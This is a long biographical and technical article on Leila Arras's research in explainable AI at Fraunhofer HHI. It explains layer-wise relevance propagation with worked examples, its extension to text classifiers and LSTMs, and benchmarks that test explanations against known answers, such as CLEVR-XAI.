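# Leila Arras: career and research in explainable AI

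## Her career, her colleagues and the problem she works on

Leila Arras is a computer scientist in Berlin who works on explainable AI (XAI), which tries to make AI models' decisions understandable to people. She is a doctoral researcher and research associate at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), an applied research institute whose fields include video, wireless communication and AI. She studies which parts of a single input, such as the words in a film review or the pixels in a photograph, led a trained neural network to its output, and how to check that such an explanation is right.

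### Education and posts

Arras belongs to HHI's Explainable Artificial Intelligence group and to the Graduate School of BIFOLD, Berlin's institute for machine learning and data research. BIFOLD's undated profile, *Leila Arras*, describes her as a doctoral researcher and lists publications up to February 2025. She holds an M.Sc. in computer science with distinction from Technische Universität Berlin (TU Berlin), where she specialised in machine learning and scalable data science.

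The earliest trace of Arras in research is an acknowledgment in a 2014 article by Nadja Betzler, Robert Bredereck and Rolf Niedermeier, which her Fraunhofer HHI home page lists under "previous work". The article is about Kemeny rank aggregation, the problem of combining several rankings of the same candidates into one that reverses as few of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. Finding an exact solution takes a great deal of computing, and the three researchers worked out ways to shrink the problem before a solver starts on it. There is no record of what Arras contributed.

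Her publications start in August 2016 with a workshop paper on explaining text classifiers. A year later, *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) listed HHI's Machine Learning Group first among its affiliations, so she was probably at the institute by then.

Neither HHI nor BIFOLD gives the date of her master's degree, any earlier degree, the year she joined the institute or the name of a doctoral supervisor, and neither lists a completed thesis. Two professors have co-authored many of her papers, but co-authorship is not evidence of supervision. In early 2026, the newest entry on her page in dblp, the main computer-science bibliography, was a paper from February 2025.

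### The Berlin group and her publications

Wojciech Samek co-authored all twelve works that HHI and BIFOLD together list for Arras. He heads HHI's AI department and is a professor at TU Berlin, where he received his doctorate in machine learning in 2014, according to BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Wojciech Samek*. Fraunhofer HHI lists Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin as the heads of its Explainable AI group and Arras as a member. Lapuschkin co-authored two of the twelve works, a 2022 epidemiology article and the 2025 paper on language models.

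Klaus-Robert Müller, who heads the Machine Learning Group at TU Berlin and co-directs BIFOLD, co-authored six of Arras's works, all from 2016 to 2022. Grégoire Montavon, who has led a BIFOLD research group on the foundations and algorithms of explainable AI, co-authored five. Ahmed Osman worked with her on four. Two of those concern tests of explanations for image models, including the benchmark CLEVR-XAI, and Osman and Arras share first authorship of both.

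Arras is first or joint first author of eight of the twelve works on the list, which date from 2016 to 2025 and comprise four journal articles, three book chapters, three workshop papers and two preprints. There are somewhat fewer separate projects than works, since the 2017 article on text documents extends the 2016 workshop paper. The eight works that she led or co-led are all about producing or testing explanations. They include the extension of the group's method to LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word, and her most recent paper, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), with Bruno Puri, Patrick Kahardipraja, Lapuschkin and Samek. She was a middle author on three of the other four, which are applied works on causes of disease, air pollution and geographic data. The fourth is a textbook chapter.

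Arras appears to have given no interviews and made no public statements on AI risk or regulation. Her documented outreach is a demonstration at the open day of Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research, which BIFOLD's *Gazing into the AI Black Box* (2023) announced for 19 and 20 August that year. Visitors picked a photo of an everyday scene and typed a simple question about it. In an example from BIFOLD's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the photo shows two people and the question is whether the person on the left is female. The model gave probabilities of 70% for "yes", 28% for "no" and 1% for "can be". The screen then showed which parts of the photo had mattered by fading the rest to white. BIFOLD thanked Arras, Lorenz Hufe, Bruno Puri and Ekkehard Schnoor for presenting the demonstration.

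### Right answers for the wrong reason

A faded photo of this kind can expose a model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. The Berlin group's standard example is an image classifier that had learned to identify horse pictures by a copyright watermark rather than the animal, as Fraunhofer HHI recalls in *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, a look back at ten years of the field. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a watermark, according to BIFOLD's *Reflections on ten years of AI research and a look ahead*. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the watermark, and it classified a car as a horse when they added the watermark to the car's picture.

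Those two changes to the pictures are stronger evidence than any heatmap, a coloured overlay that suggests which pixels are important, because they show how editing a picture affects the answer.

This classifier had won a competition. In their 2022 textbook chapter, *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues compare it to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but picked the correct answer by watching the questioner's body language. An accuracy score won't reveal that a model relies on the tags as long as the test pictures carry the same tags as the training pictures, so the model fails only later, on horses photographed by someone else.

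The chapter describes debugging as one use of explanations. Doctors responsible for a diagnosis also need to be able to verify what an AI assistant bases its prediction on. Explanations can help check that a model ignores features such as age or social status, although a model may ignore age itself and still rely on something correlated with it. Samek and colleagues also point to a right to explanation in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation for people subject to automated decisions. In science, explaining a model that predicts how long patients survive may draw attention to genes that nobody had connected with the disease.

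### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Most of Arras's work is based on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that predates her first paper. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced it in July 2015 in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and tried it on photographs, handwritten digits and synthetic pictures of geometric shapes. Arras was not one of the paper's six authors, who included Montavon, Müller and Samek.

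Fraunhofer HHI describes LRP as "the first method to systematically explain the decisions of neural networks". The claim to be first depends heavily on the word "systematically", because other researchers had already published heatmaps for image networks by 2014. They computed some of these from the output's rate of change with respect to each pixel, whereas LRP divides up the whole output score. Arras and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture of a car, where the rate of change shows what would make the picture more or less of a car, while LRP addresses what makes it a car at all.

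The idea is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If two inputs have values 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −1, the output is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. The natural score for each input, its *relevance*, is the term it adds to the sum, so the relevances are 6 and −1. A positive relevance is evidence for the output, and a negative one is evidence against it. In a classifier that separates city scenes from other pictures, buildings and cars would get positive relevances and trees negative ones.

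The two relevances add up to 5, the output. This property is called *conservation*, and it means readers can treat the relevances as shares of the total evidence. It holds only approximately in practice, because most models add a constant, the bias term, that doesn't come from any input. With a bias of 1, the output in the example would be 6, but the inputs would account for only 5 of it.

The linear recipe does not carry over directly to a deep network, because the network is not a single weighted sum. Samek and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the function x × y. Near zero, its two inputs matter only jointly, and neither has a contribution of its own. A real network contains thousands of such interactions. LRP handles this by applying the linear recipe to one layer at a time. It starts with the output score and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons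 that feed it in proportion to what each contributed.

Suppose the two inputs feed two neurons, A and B, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. A has the weights 3 and −1, and B has the weights 1 and 1. The output is A plus twice B. For the inputs 2 and 1, A is 5, B is 3 and the output is 11. In the backward pass, A receives a relevance of 5 and B receives 6. A splits its 5 into 6 and −1, as above. B received 2 from the first input and 1 from the second, so it splits its 6 into 4 and 2. The first input ends up with 6 + 4 = 10 and the second with −1 + 2 = 1, which again total 11.

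If the inputs change to 1 and 4, A's sum is −1, so A is zero and gets no relevance. B is 5 and the output is 10. B receives all 10 units of relevance and passes 2 to the first input and 8 to the second. The weights are the same, but the second input now matters most. An LRP explanation therefore applies only to the input values it was computed for and cannot serve as a general ranking of features.

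Bach and colleagues' basic rule is the same procedure in symbols. Write aⱼ for the value of neuron j, wⱼₖ for the weight of its connection to neuron k in the layer above, and Rₖ for the relevance that k has already received. Then

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ) · Rₖ

where h runs over all the neurons that feed k. The fraction is j's share of k's input. The share is negative when j pushes k's sum in the opposite direction from the rest, and this is how negative relevance arises.

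The fraction produces very large scores when contributions nearly cancel. If two neurons contribute 6 and −5.9 to a third, the sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into 60 and −59. A common remedy is to add a small number, ε, to the denominator. With ε = 0.1 the scores fall to 30 and −29.5. This makes them more stable but breaks conservation, because they now add up to 0.5 and half the relevance has disappeared. Samek and colleagues advise using the basic rule only for simple functions, such as the top layers of an image network, because its results become noisy in deep ones. They use other rules in the lower layers.

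Conservation is also a weaker guarantee than it may seem. Bach and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, a rule that distributes the output in proportion to the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. The table shows this rule applied to the linear example, with *sensitivity*, the output's rate of change with respect to each input, for comparison.

| Score | First input | Second input | Sum |
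|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Basic LRP rule | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Shares by size, ignoring sign | 4.3 | 0.7 | 5 |

The scores in the last row add up exactly to the output, but they are misleading because they present evidence against the output as evidence for it. Sensitivity gets the signs right here, but its scores would be the same for any other pair of inputs. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP by a set of constraints that many different rules can satisfy, and they warn that a decomposition may satisfy conservation without being meaningful. Seven years later, according to the textbook chapter, there was still no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation. So checking that the scores add up is not enough to identify a good heatmap, and much of Arras's work is about finding other tests.

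LRP is fast because it needs only a single backward pass through the network, and a graphics processor can produce hundreds of explanations per second. Methods that treat the model as a black box have to run it many times on altered inputs, but they work on any model. LRP needs access to the network's internals and a suitable rule for every type of layer. The basic rule covers weighted sums, but an LSTM also multiplies signals by one another, so researchers must choose how to divide the relevance of a product between its two factors.

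## Explaining text classifiers and recurrent networks

LRP was first used on images, where a heatmap can show each pixel's relevance at the pixel's own position. In text, a neural network takes in each word as a list of numbers, and the relevance of a single number means little to a reader. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) were the first to apply LRP to natural language processing (NLP), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*. They added up the relevances of each word's numbers to get one score for the word.

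### From numbers to words

Their network sorted posts from 20Newsgroups, a public collection from twenty online discussion groups on subjects such as space, medicine and motorcycles. They trained it on 11,314 posts and tested it on 7,532. Each word entered the network as a list of 300 numbers from word2vec, which gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. The network had 800 filters, each of which scanned the text for a pattern two words at a time. The network kept only the strongest response of each filter and used these 800 values to compute a score for each of the twenty topics. It put 80.19% of the test posts in the right group.

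To explain a topic's score, LRP first uses the basic rule to divide it among the 800 values. Each value passes its relevance to the pair of words that produced it. The other pairs get no relevance from that filter because the network discarded their responses. The basic rule then divides the relevance among the numbers for the two words. A word's relevance is the sum of the relevances of its 300 numbers, which preserves conservation.

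A post can have a different explanation for each topic. In one post from the space group, LRP gave the word "ride" a strongly negative relevance for topics other than motorcycles. Sensitivity analysis, the comparison method, gave it a weakly positive score. The version used here squares the rates of change, so it cannot mark a word as evidence against a topic.

### The word-deletion test

A heatmap that highlights "orbit" in a post about space looks convincing, but perhaps only because a person would have picked the same word. A better check is to delete the highlighted words and see whether the network's answer changes. The group had already used this idea on images. In their longer 2017 article, Arras and colleagues deleted up to 50 words from each of 4,963 test posts by replacing the words' numbers with zeros, and they ran the test in three ways:

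- In posts that the network had classified correctly, they first deleted the words with the highest relevance for the right topic. If the explanation is good, accuracy should fall quickly.
- In misclassified posts, they first deleted the words with the lowest relevance for the right topic. Accuracy should rise, because these words spoke against the right answer.
- In misclassified posts, they first deleted the words with the highest relevance for the wrong topic that the network had chosen. Accuracy should rise here too.

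LRP caused the largest change in all three tests, ahead of sensitivity analysis and random deletion. The second test was hardly fair to sensitivity analysis, which gives its lowest scores to words that don't matter, and deleting those words had even less effect than deleting words at random. But LRP also had the largest effect in the first test, which is fairer to sensitivity analysis.

The two methods picked the same most relevant word in 81.9% of 1,165 posts about space, medicine and computer graphics, but the same top four words in only 4.0%.

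The deletion test has two weaknesses. A text full of zeros is unlike anything the network saw in training, so some of the change in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of particular words. The test also depends only on the order of the relevance scores, so scores of 10 and 9 lead to the same deletions as scores of 10 and 1.

### Equal accuracy, different reasons

The 2017 article also added a second kind of classifier, a linear support vector machine (SVM) that works from weighted word counts and ignores word order. The SVM reached 80.10% accuracy, nearly the same as the best network. According to the article's statement of contributions, Arras alone performed the experiments.

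The two models' explanations were quite different. The network's most relevant words for space included "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA". The SVM's list for the same topic included the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho". In the training data, 79.1% of the 201 occurrences of "henry" were in space posts, and "nicho" appeared in only nine posts, all about space. For medicine, the SVM's list included "she", mainly because one test post used the word 18 times.

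The SVM really did use "henry" as evidence for space, much as the horse classifier used the watermark. It is a linear model, so the relevances come directly from the sum it computes, and these odd words are not a fault of the explanation. The network could also handle words missing from its training data, such as "weightlessness", because word2vec had placed them near related words.

Arras and colleagues then tried to put a number on this difference. They condensed each post into a *document summary vector*, a sum of its word vectors in which each word counts in proportion to its relevance:

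d = Σₜ Rₜ · xₜ

Here xₜ is the vector, or list of numbers, for word t, and Rₜ is the word's relevance. If a post had two words with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and relevances 3 and 1, its summary would be (3, 1). A finer version multiplies each number in a word's vector by that number's own relevance, which helps with words that have several meanings.

Their *explanatory power index* measures how well these summaries separate the topics. A simple second classifier labels each post in one half of the test set by a vote among the most similar summaries in the other half. With the finer version, the best network scored 80.8% with LRP and 79.9% with sensitivity analysis. The SVM with LRP scored 79.8%. Weighting the word vectors by a standard measure of how distinctive each word is, instead of by relevances, gave 68.2%.

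The index is weaker evidence than the deletion test. The researchers computed the relevances for the topic that the model had predicted, so each summary already contains some information about that prediction, and it is unsurprising that the summaries sort posts about as well as the model does. The index also does not penalise bad reasons, since "henry" can help the second classifier just as "orbit" can. The network's lead over the SVM was significant only at the 10% level, although its summaries were much more compact, at 300 numbers compared with the SVM's 70,631.

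### Gates and signals

At each word, an LSTM updates its memory cell as follows:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new signal

A third gate, the output gate, controls how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. The basic LRP rule covers the sum but not the products.

Suppose a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, and the product, 2, has received a relevance of 2. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) proposed giving all of that relevance to the signal and none to the gate. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019), a comparison of explanation methods, calls this "signal-take-all". An equal split, which José Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018 for reinforcement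 learning, gives 1 to each.

Signal-take-all gives the gate no relevance, but the gate has already affected how much the signal receives. If the gate had been fully open, the product would have been 4 and would have received a larger share of the relevance from the layer above. On this view, a gate only controls how much information passes, so giving it relevance as well would count it twice.

In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) added a mathematical argument for giving the signal all the credit when it is multiplied by a gate. They looked for the nearest point at which the product is zero and credited each factor for its change from there. The function that computes the gate never quite reaches zero, so the product is zero only when the signal is. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of 4, the signal changes from 0 to 4 while the gate stays the same,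 so the signal gets all the credit. The calculation is exact only if the LSTM omits tanh, the function that normally squashes the signal into the range from −1 to 1.

The argument for an equal split is that a product depends on both factors. If either one is zero, the product is zero, and arithmetic alone gives no reason to favor one over the other. This argument is strong if the network uses a gate to store a fact about the input.

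### The film-review experiment

The 2017 team tried signal-take-all on a model that combined two LSTMs, one reading forwards and one backwards. Other researchers had trained it to rate film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank on a five-point scale, from very negative to very positive. It chose the correct rating for 46.3% of the 2,210 test sentences. Its accuracy was 82.9% when it only had to distinguish positive from negative.

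Arras and colleagues deleted up to five words from each of the 1,849 sentences that had at least ten words. Deleting words selected by LRP again had a stronger effect than deleting those selected by sensitivity analysis or at random, whether the network had rated the sentences correctly or wrongly. A variant of LRP with exact conservation did slightly worse than the standard version.

The team also ranked all words in the test set by their relevance for "very positive". LRP's top ten included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", and its bottom ten included "forgettable" and "shame". The top ten for sensitivity analysis included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", which are strong words but not positive ones. Both top tens also included the neutral word "wall".

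In explanations for the class "very negative", the "n't" in "isn't funny" had positive relevance, but the "n't" in "don't waste your money" had negative relevance. The network had apparently learned that a negation softens a harsh word, and it applied this even where the negation is part of the warning.

### What the Linz collaboration found

Arras wrote the 2019 chapter with Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM, and his group at Johannes Kepler University Linz. She and Arjona-Medina shared first authorship, so the proponents of the two rules were now testing them together.

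Arras and colleagues repeated the deletion test on the same film-review network. Signal-take-all was among the best methods for finding words that supported the right class. Neither the equal split nor a proportional split, which divides the relevance as if the network had added the gate and the signal, did much better than random deletion.

The second test used LSTMs with a single memory cell, which had learned to add two marked numbers in a sequence and ignore the rest. A correct explanation should give relevance only to those two numbers, in proportion to their values. The table shows averages over 50 trained networks.

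| Rule for products | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.95% |
| Equal split | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% |
| Proportional split | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% |

Signal-take-all also passed when the task was subtraction. But its results got worse in LSTMs with more memory cells. The researchers suspected that these networks were using their gates to store the numbers, which would violate the assumption behind the rule.

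One response was to change the LSTM. In a standard LSTM, the relevance that reaches an early word shrinks with every forget gate on the way back. With forget gates of 0.9, a word 20 steps back keeps only about 12% of the relevance it would otherwise get. The chapter proposes a simplified LSTM with three main changes:

- The forget gate is always 1, so nothing fades.
- The signals are always positive, so contributions to the memory cannot cancel out and inflate the scores. Negative bias terms keep the memory from growing too fast.
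- The input reaches the memory only through the signal. The remaining gates depend only on the network's own earlier outputs, which leaves relevance a more direct route back to the input.

A stricter version drops the output gate too, and the simplest has no gates. These networks are easier to explain but less flexible. Arras and colleagues expected that such networks might need more memory cells to solve the same problems, and left studying the networks' abilities to future work.

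The team then trained the stricter version, which still has an input gate, on a small game. A player moves left or right along a line to pick up a moneybag and coins. Only coins collected after the moneybag count toward the reward, which comes at the end. The LSTM learned to predict the reward from the record of a game, and LRP divided the prediction among the player's steps.

This time signal-take-all failed, giving relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, without which the coins would have been worthless. The network had stored the fact that the player had the moneybag and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter, so the moneybag affected the prediction only through a gate. The equal and proportional splits both gave relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it, although a little relevance stayed in the memory cell.

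The game shows that the right rule depends on where a network stores its information, which users usually don't know in advance. It does not overturn the earlier results, because the simplified LSTM computes its signals with the same kind of function as its gates. Neither factor can therefore reach zero, and the mathematical argument for signal-take-all does not apply. The evidence also consists of only a few example games, and the researchers did not test whether a player would learn better from the redistributed rewards.

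### An independent study of grammar

Researchers outside Berlin soon adopted signal-take-all. Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018) used it in their own comparison of explanation methods, *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*. Hao (2020) used it in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* to investigate a language model rather than to test LRP.

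Yiding Hao, then at Yale University, wanted to know how an LSTM trained on Wikipedia predicts whether a verb is singular or plural. After "The keys on the table", it should score "are" higher than "is". It could do this by finding the subject, "keys", or by relying on an accidental pattern. Hao applied LRP to the difference between the logits of the two verb forms and counted how often the subject noun had the largest absolute relevance. The table shows four of the ten sentence types.

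| Example sentence | Right verb form | Subject most relevant |
|---|---|---|
| The senators laugh | 100% | 65% |
| The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84% | 32% |
| The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69% | 16% |
| The farmers smile and swim | 99% | 25% |

The two percentages had a correlation of 0.65 across all ten types. Hao concluded that the model generally gets the verb right by identifying the subject. The exception was sentences like the one about the officers, where the model seemed to follow the nearer noun, "parents", and did only a little better than chance. A low score in the last column doesn't necessarily mean that the model chose the verb for a bad reason. In the sentence about the farmers, it can copy the plural from "smile", which has to agree with the same subject.

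Some findings are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. "The" often had about as much relevance as the noun after it, although it doesn't show whether the noun is singular or plural. Capitalising the first word of each sentence raised accuracy on the surgeon type from 65% to 84%, and Hao suggested that a capital "The" helps the model predict which noun is the subject. This cue is useful in English, but relying on it is closer to a shortcut than to grammar. Hao also treated the gates as fixed multipliers, as signal-take-all requires. If the model passed on the subject's grammatical number through a gate, as the Linz network did with the moneybag, the relevance scores would not show it.

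### Health, pollution and maps

Arras's publication list includes three applied works, dating from 2022 and 2023. In *Causes of Outcome Learning* (2022), Andreas Rieckmann and colleagues developed a method for separating common combinations of potential causes of a health outcome. Sara Mirzavand Borujeni, Arras and two colleagues (2023) worked on an explainable network for forecasting pollution. The network used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are related to the LSTM and also multiply signals by gates. The 2017 rule was designed for both types of unit. The third work is a handbook chapter on explainability in AI for geographic data.

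LRP suits such problems because it explains one prediction at a time. It can divide a person's predicted disease risk among their exposures, and people whose risk divides in similar ways may form a group worth studying. For a pollution forecast, it can show which measurements and hours the network relied on.

LRP cannot show that a factor causes a disease. Suppose smokers drink more coffee, and a model without data on smoking predicts lung disease from coffee. LRP would correctly give coffee a high relevance because the model relies on it, but giving up coffee would not protect anyone's lungs. In their subtitle, Rieckmann and colleagues are careful to call the method "causal inference-inspired" and the causes "potential". Finding out whether an exposure causes a disease requires assumptions about what else affects both, or an experiment that changes the exposure.

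## Testing explanations against known answers

An odd-looking heatmap can mean that either the explanation or the model is wrong, and readers can't tell which from the heatmap alone. A plausible heatmap is also ambiguous, since it may only match the reader's expectations. The word-deletion test doesn't depend on those expectations, but it uses texts with words missing. Arras and her colleagues therefore also built tests in which they knew beforehand which parts of the input held the answer. Those parts are the *ground truth* for the explanation.

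### Addition and subtraction

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* compares LRP with other kinds of methods on the adding task, where signal-take-all did so well. Each step of the input is a pair of numbers. At two steps, the first slot holds a number to be added and the second holds zero. At every other step, the first slot holds zero and the second holds a random number. For the input (0, 0.7), (0.8, 0), (0, 0.6), (0.5, 0), the sum is 1.3 and the correct relevances of the four steps are 0, 0.8, 0 and 0.5. Earlier versions of the task flagged the two numbers with separate markers. The team dropped these because it was unclear how much relevance a marker should get.

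In a second task, the network had to subtract the later number from the earlier one. A network can add two numbers in any order, but to subtract them it has to keep track of which came first. The team trained the LSTMs on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14.

They compared LRP with three main alternatives. Gradient×Input multiplies each input value by the output's rate of change with respect to that input. Occlusion sets one input to zero and records how much the output changes. Contextual decomposition (CD), a method for LSTMs, splits the network's calculation into a part due to a chosen word and a part due to everything else. All three were also nearly perfect on addition. The table shows the results for subtraction, where the ideal correlations are 1 and −1.

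| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP (signal-take-all) | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Gradient×Input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| CD | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |

Occlusion probably failed because the networks always received two relevant numbers in training, so their output is unreliable when one is missing. CD replaces the curved functions inside the LSTM with straight-line approximations, and the team suspected that these become inaccurate when gates are close to fully open or shut.

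The task favors Gradient×Input because the correct output is a difference, a − b, and for such a function the rate of change times the input is exactly right. Predicting the sentiment of film reviews requires a more complex function. On the sentiment network, the team deleted up to three words per sentence and measured the change in accuracy on a scale where random deletion scores 0 and occlusion measured in probabilities scores 100. That form of occlusion has a built-in advantage because it works the same way as the test.

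| Words deleted | LRP (signal-take-all) | CD | Gradient×Input | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, in correctly classified sentences | 97 | 92 | 66 | 35 |
| Least relevant first, in misclassified sentences | 49 | 36 | 31 | −18 |

CD did well on sentiment after failing at subtraction, while Gradient×Input did well at subtraction but poorly on sentiment. Only LRP with signal-take-all was near the top in both experiments. The researchers considered passing the arithmetic test necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. Signal-take-all's failure in the moneybag game supports their view.

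The team also looked at 213 short phrases like "not good" that the network rated negative. On average, the negation had a relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. These values make sense to a reader, but nobody knows what the correct ones would be.

### Questions about computer-generated scenes

CLEVR-XAI applies the same idea to images. Arras, Osman and Samek built it on CLEVR, a public collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about them, and described it in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020). The journal version appeared in May 2022. Each scene shows 3 to 10 balls, cubes and cylinders on a grey surface. The objects come in eight colours, two sizes and two materials, and often partly hide one another.

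Arras and colleagues made the masks using the software that generates the scenes. They rendered every scene a second time with the lights off and a different flat colour for each object, which shows which pixels belong to which object. Each question is also a small program. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the program narrows the list of objects to one and looks up its material. Running it gives both the right answer and the object the answer depends on, and that object's pixels form the mask.

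The dataset has 10,000 images and two sets of questions:

- The 39,761 simple questions ask for the shape, colour, size or material of a single object.
- The 100,000 complex questions also involve comparing, counting and spatial relations, with programs of up to 24 steps.

Complex questions have no single correct mask. If the question is how many objects are to the left of the grey cube, the narrowest mask covers only the cube, and a wider one also covers the objects to its left. Arras and colleagues made three such masks, from narrow to wide, and a fourth that covers all objects in the scene.

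They tested the explanations on a Relation Network, which compares pairs of image regions in light of the question. After training on the original CLEVR data, it answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. They scored only explanations of correct answers. In one excluded case, the network called a yellow ball brown, and no method put any relevance on the ball. The network had apparently relied on a small brown cylinder instead, so a score of zero would have penalized the explanation for the network's mistake. They also left out complex questions about counting, at which the network was weaker, and complex questions about whether an object exists when the answer was no. The filtering is sensible, but the ranking therefore covers only correct answers, while people who debug a model mostly need explanations of its errors.

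### Two measures of accuracy

*Relevance mass accuracy* is the share of all positive relevance that falls inside the mask:

mass accuracy = relevance inside the mask / relevance in the whole image

If a heatmap puts a relevance of 3 on the right object and 1 elsewhere, its mass accuracy is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

*Relevance rank accuracy* uses only the order of the pixels by relevance. For a mask of 400 pixels, it is the share of the 400 most relevant pixels that lie inside the mask. If 300 do, the rank accuracy is also 0.75. A few extreme pixels outside the mask can sharply lower the mass accuracy but hardly affect the rank accuracy. Rank accuracy reaches 1 only if every pixel of the object outranks every pixel outside it, so a faithful heatmap for a model that recognises a cube by its edges could have a mediocre rank accuracy.

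Both measures need one non-negative number per pixel, but most methods give a score for each of the three colour channels. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining these scores and reported the best one for each method. For mass accuracy, LRP and several other methods did best when the researchers squared the scores and added them up. Squaring removes minus signs and gives large scores more weight. For example, if only two pixels have non-zero scores, 3 inside the correct region and 1 outside it, squaring changes the scores to 9 and 1 and raises the mass accuracy from 0.75 to 0.90. High values in the table below partly reflect this choice.

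### The ranking

The table gives the average accuracies on the simple questions. A uniform heatmap would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03, because the target object covers an average of 428 of the 16,384 pixels.

| Method | How it scores pixels | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | Divides up the output score, with a special rule for the input layer | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Excitation Backprop | LRP without the special rule | 0.80 | 0.69 |
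| Integrated Gradients (IG) | Adds up rates of change on the way from a baseline image to the real one | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | Averages rates of change over noisy copies of the image | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backprop | Passes only positive signals back, through active neurons | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| VarGrad | Takes the variance over noisy copies instead of the average | 0.58 | 0.46 |
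| Gradient | Uses the rate of change alone | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient×Input | Multiplies the rate of change by the pixel value | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Deconvnet | Passes only positive signals back, through all neurons | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM | Enlarges a coarse map from the last convolutional layer | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The methods ranked in much the same order for complex questions, where LRP had a mass accuracy of 0.82 and IG 0.67 with the narrowest mask. Scores were higher when the network gave its answer a higher probability. For simple questions where that probability was above 0.99999, LRP's mass accuracy rose to 0.90.

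Settings mattered nearly as much as the choice of method. IG scored 0.71 with a grey baseline image, but both accuracies fell to 0.27 with the black baseline its inventors had used. This is probably because IG multiplies each pixel's score by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. The background in CLEVR is grey, so a grey baseline gives it scores near zero whatever the network does. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommended.

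LRP's results also depended on its settings. Its best version counts only contributions that raise a neuron's value. The ε version of the basic rule, which had worked for text, performed very poorly here when the researchers used it in every layer. Without masks, someone with a new model could not have found the best settings this way.

For simple questions, the researchers tuned every method on the same questions they used for the final scores, so those scores are best cases. Tuning alone can't explain the large gap between LRP and most other methods, since all of them were tuned on the same questions. Samek is also one of LRP's inventors, and in BIFOLD's *benchmarking neural network explanations* he said the team was "extremely happy" with LRP's results, so replications by other groups would be useful.

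Other tests had produced nearly the opposite ranking. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled networks' weights and checked whether the heatmaps changed. Gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Arras and colleagues replied that such tests alter the model and are too loosely related to the prediction being explained. But the two results are compatible, because a heatmap can highlight the right object and still depend too little on the network's weights.

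### Evidence outside the mask

The main objection to all such benchmarks is that a mask marks what a model *should* use. If the model reaches the right answer in another way, a faithful explanation scores low and one that merely matches human expectations scores high. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls a comparison with the ground truth "incorrect" in such cases. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates two kinds of ground truth: the features that determine the right answer in the data and those that influence the model.

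Arras and colleagues had raised the same objection to benchmarks that use real photographs, where a model may recognise a cow by the grass around it. They designed CLEVR-XAI to reduce this problem. Every scene has the same background, so the background gives no clue to the answer, and objects appear in random positions.

They also computed the scores for colour questions alone. A model might infer an object's shape from its shadow or outline, but it can find the colour only on the object. If the model often used evidence outside the mask for the other questions, the scores should be clearly higher for colour questions. But LRP's mass accuracy rose only from 0.85 to 0.87, and IG's fell from 0.71 to 0.70.

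This evidence is decent but partly circular, because it relies on the same methods the benchmark is meant to judge. A method that highlighted the target object whether or not the network used it would also get steady scores. A more direct check would be to re-render a scene with one object changed and see whether the network's answer changes. The researchers also concede that their masks leave out shadows, which the network could use.

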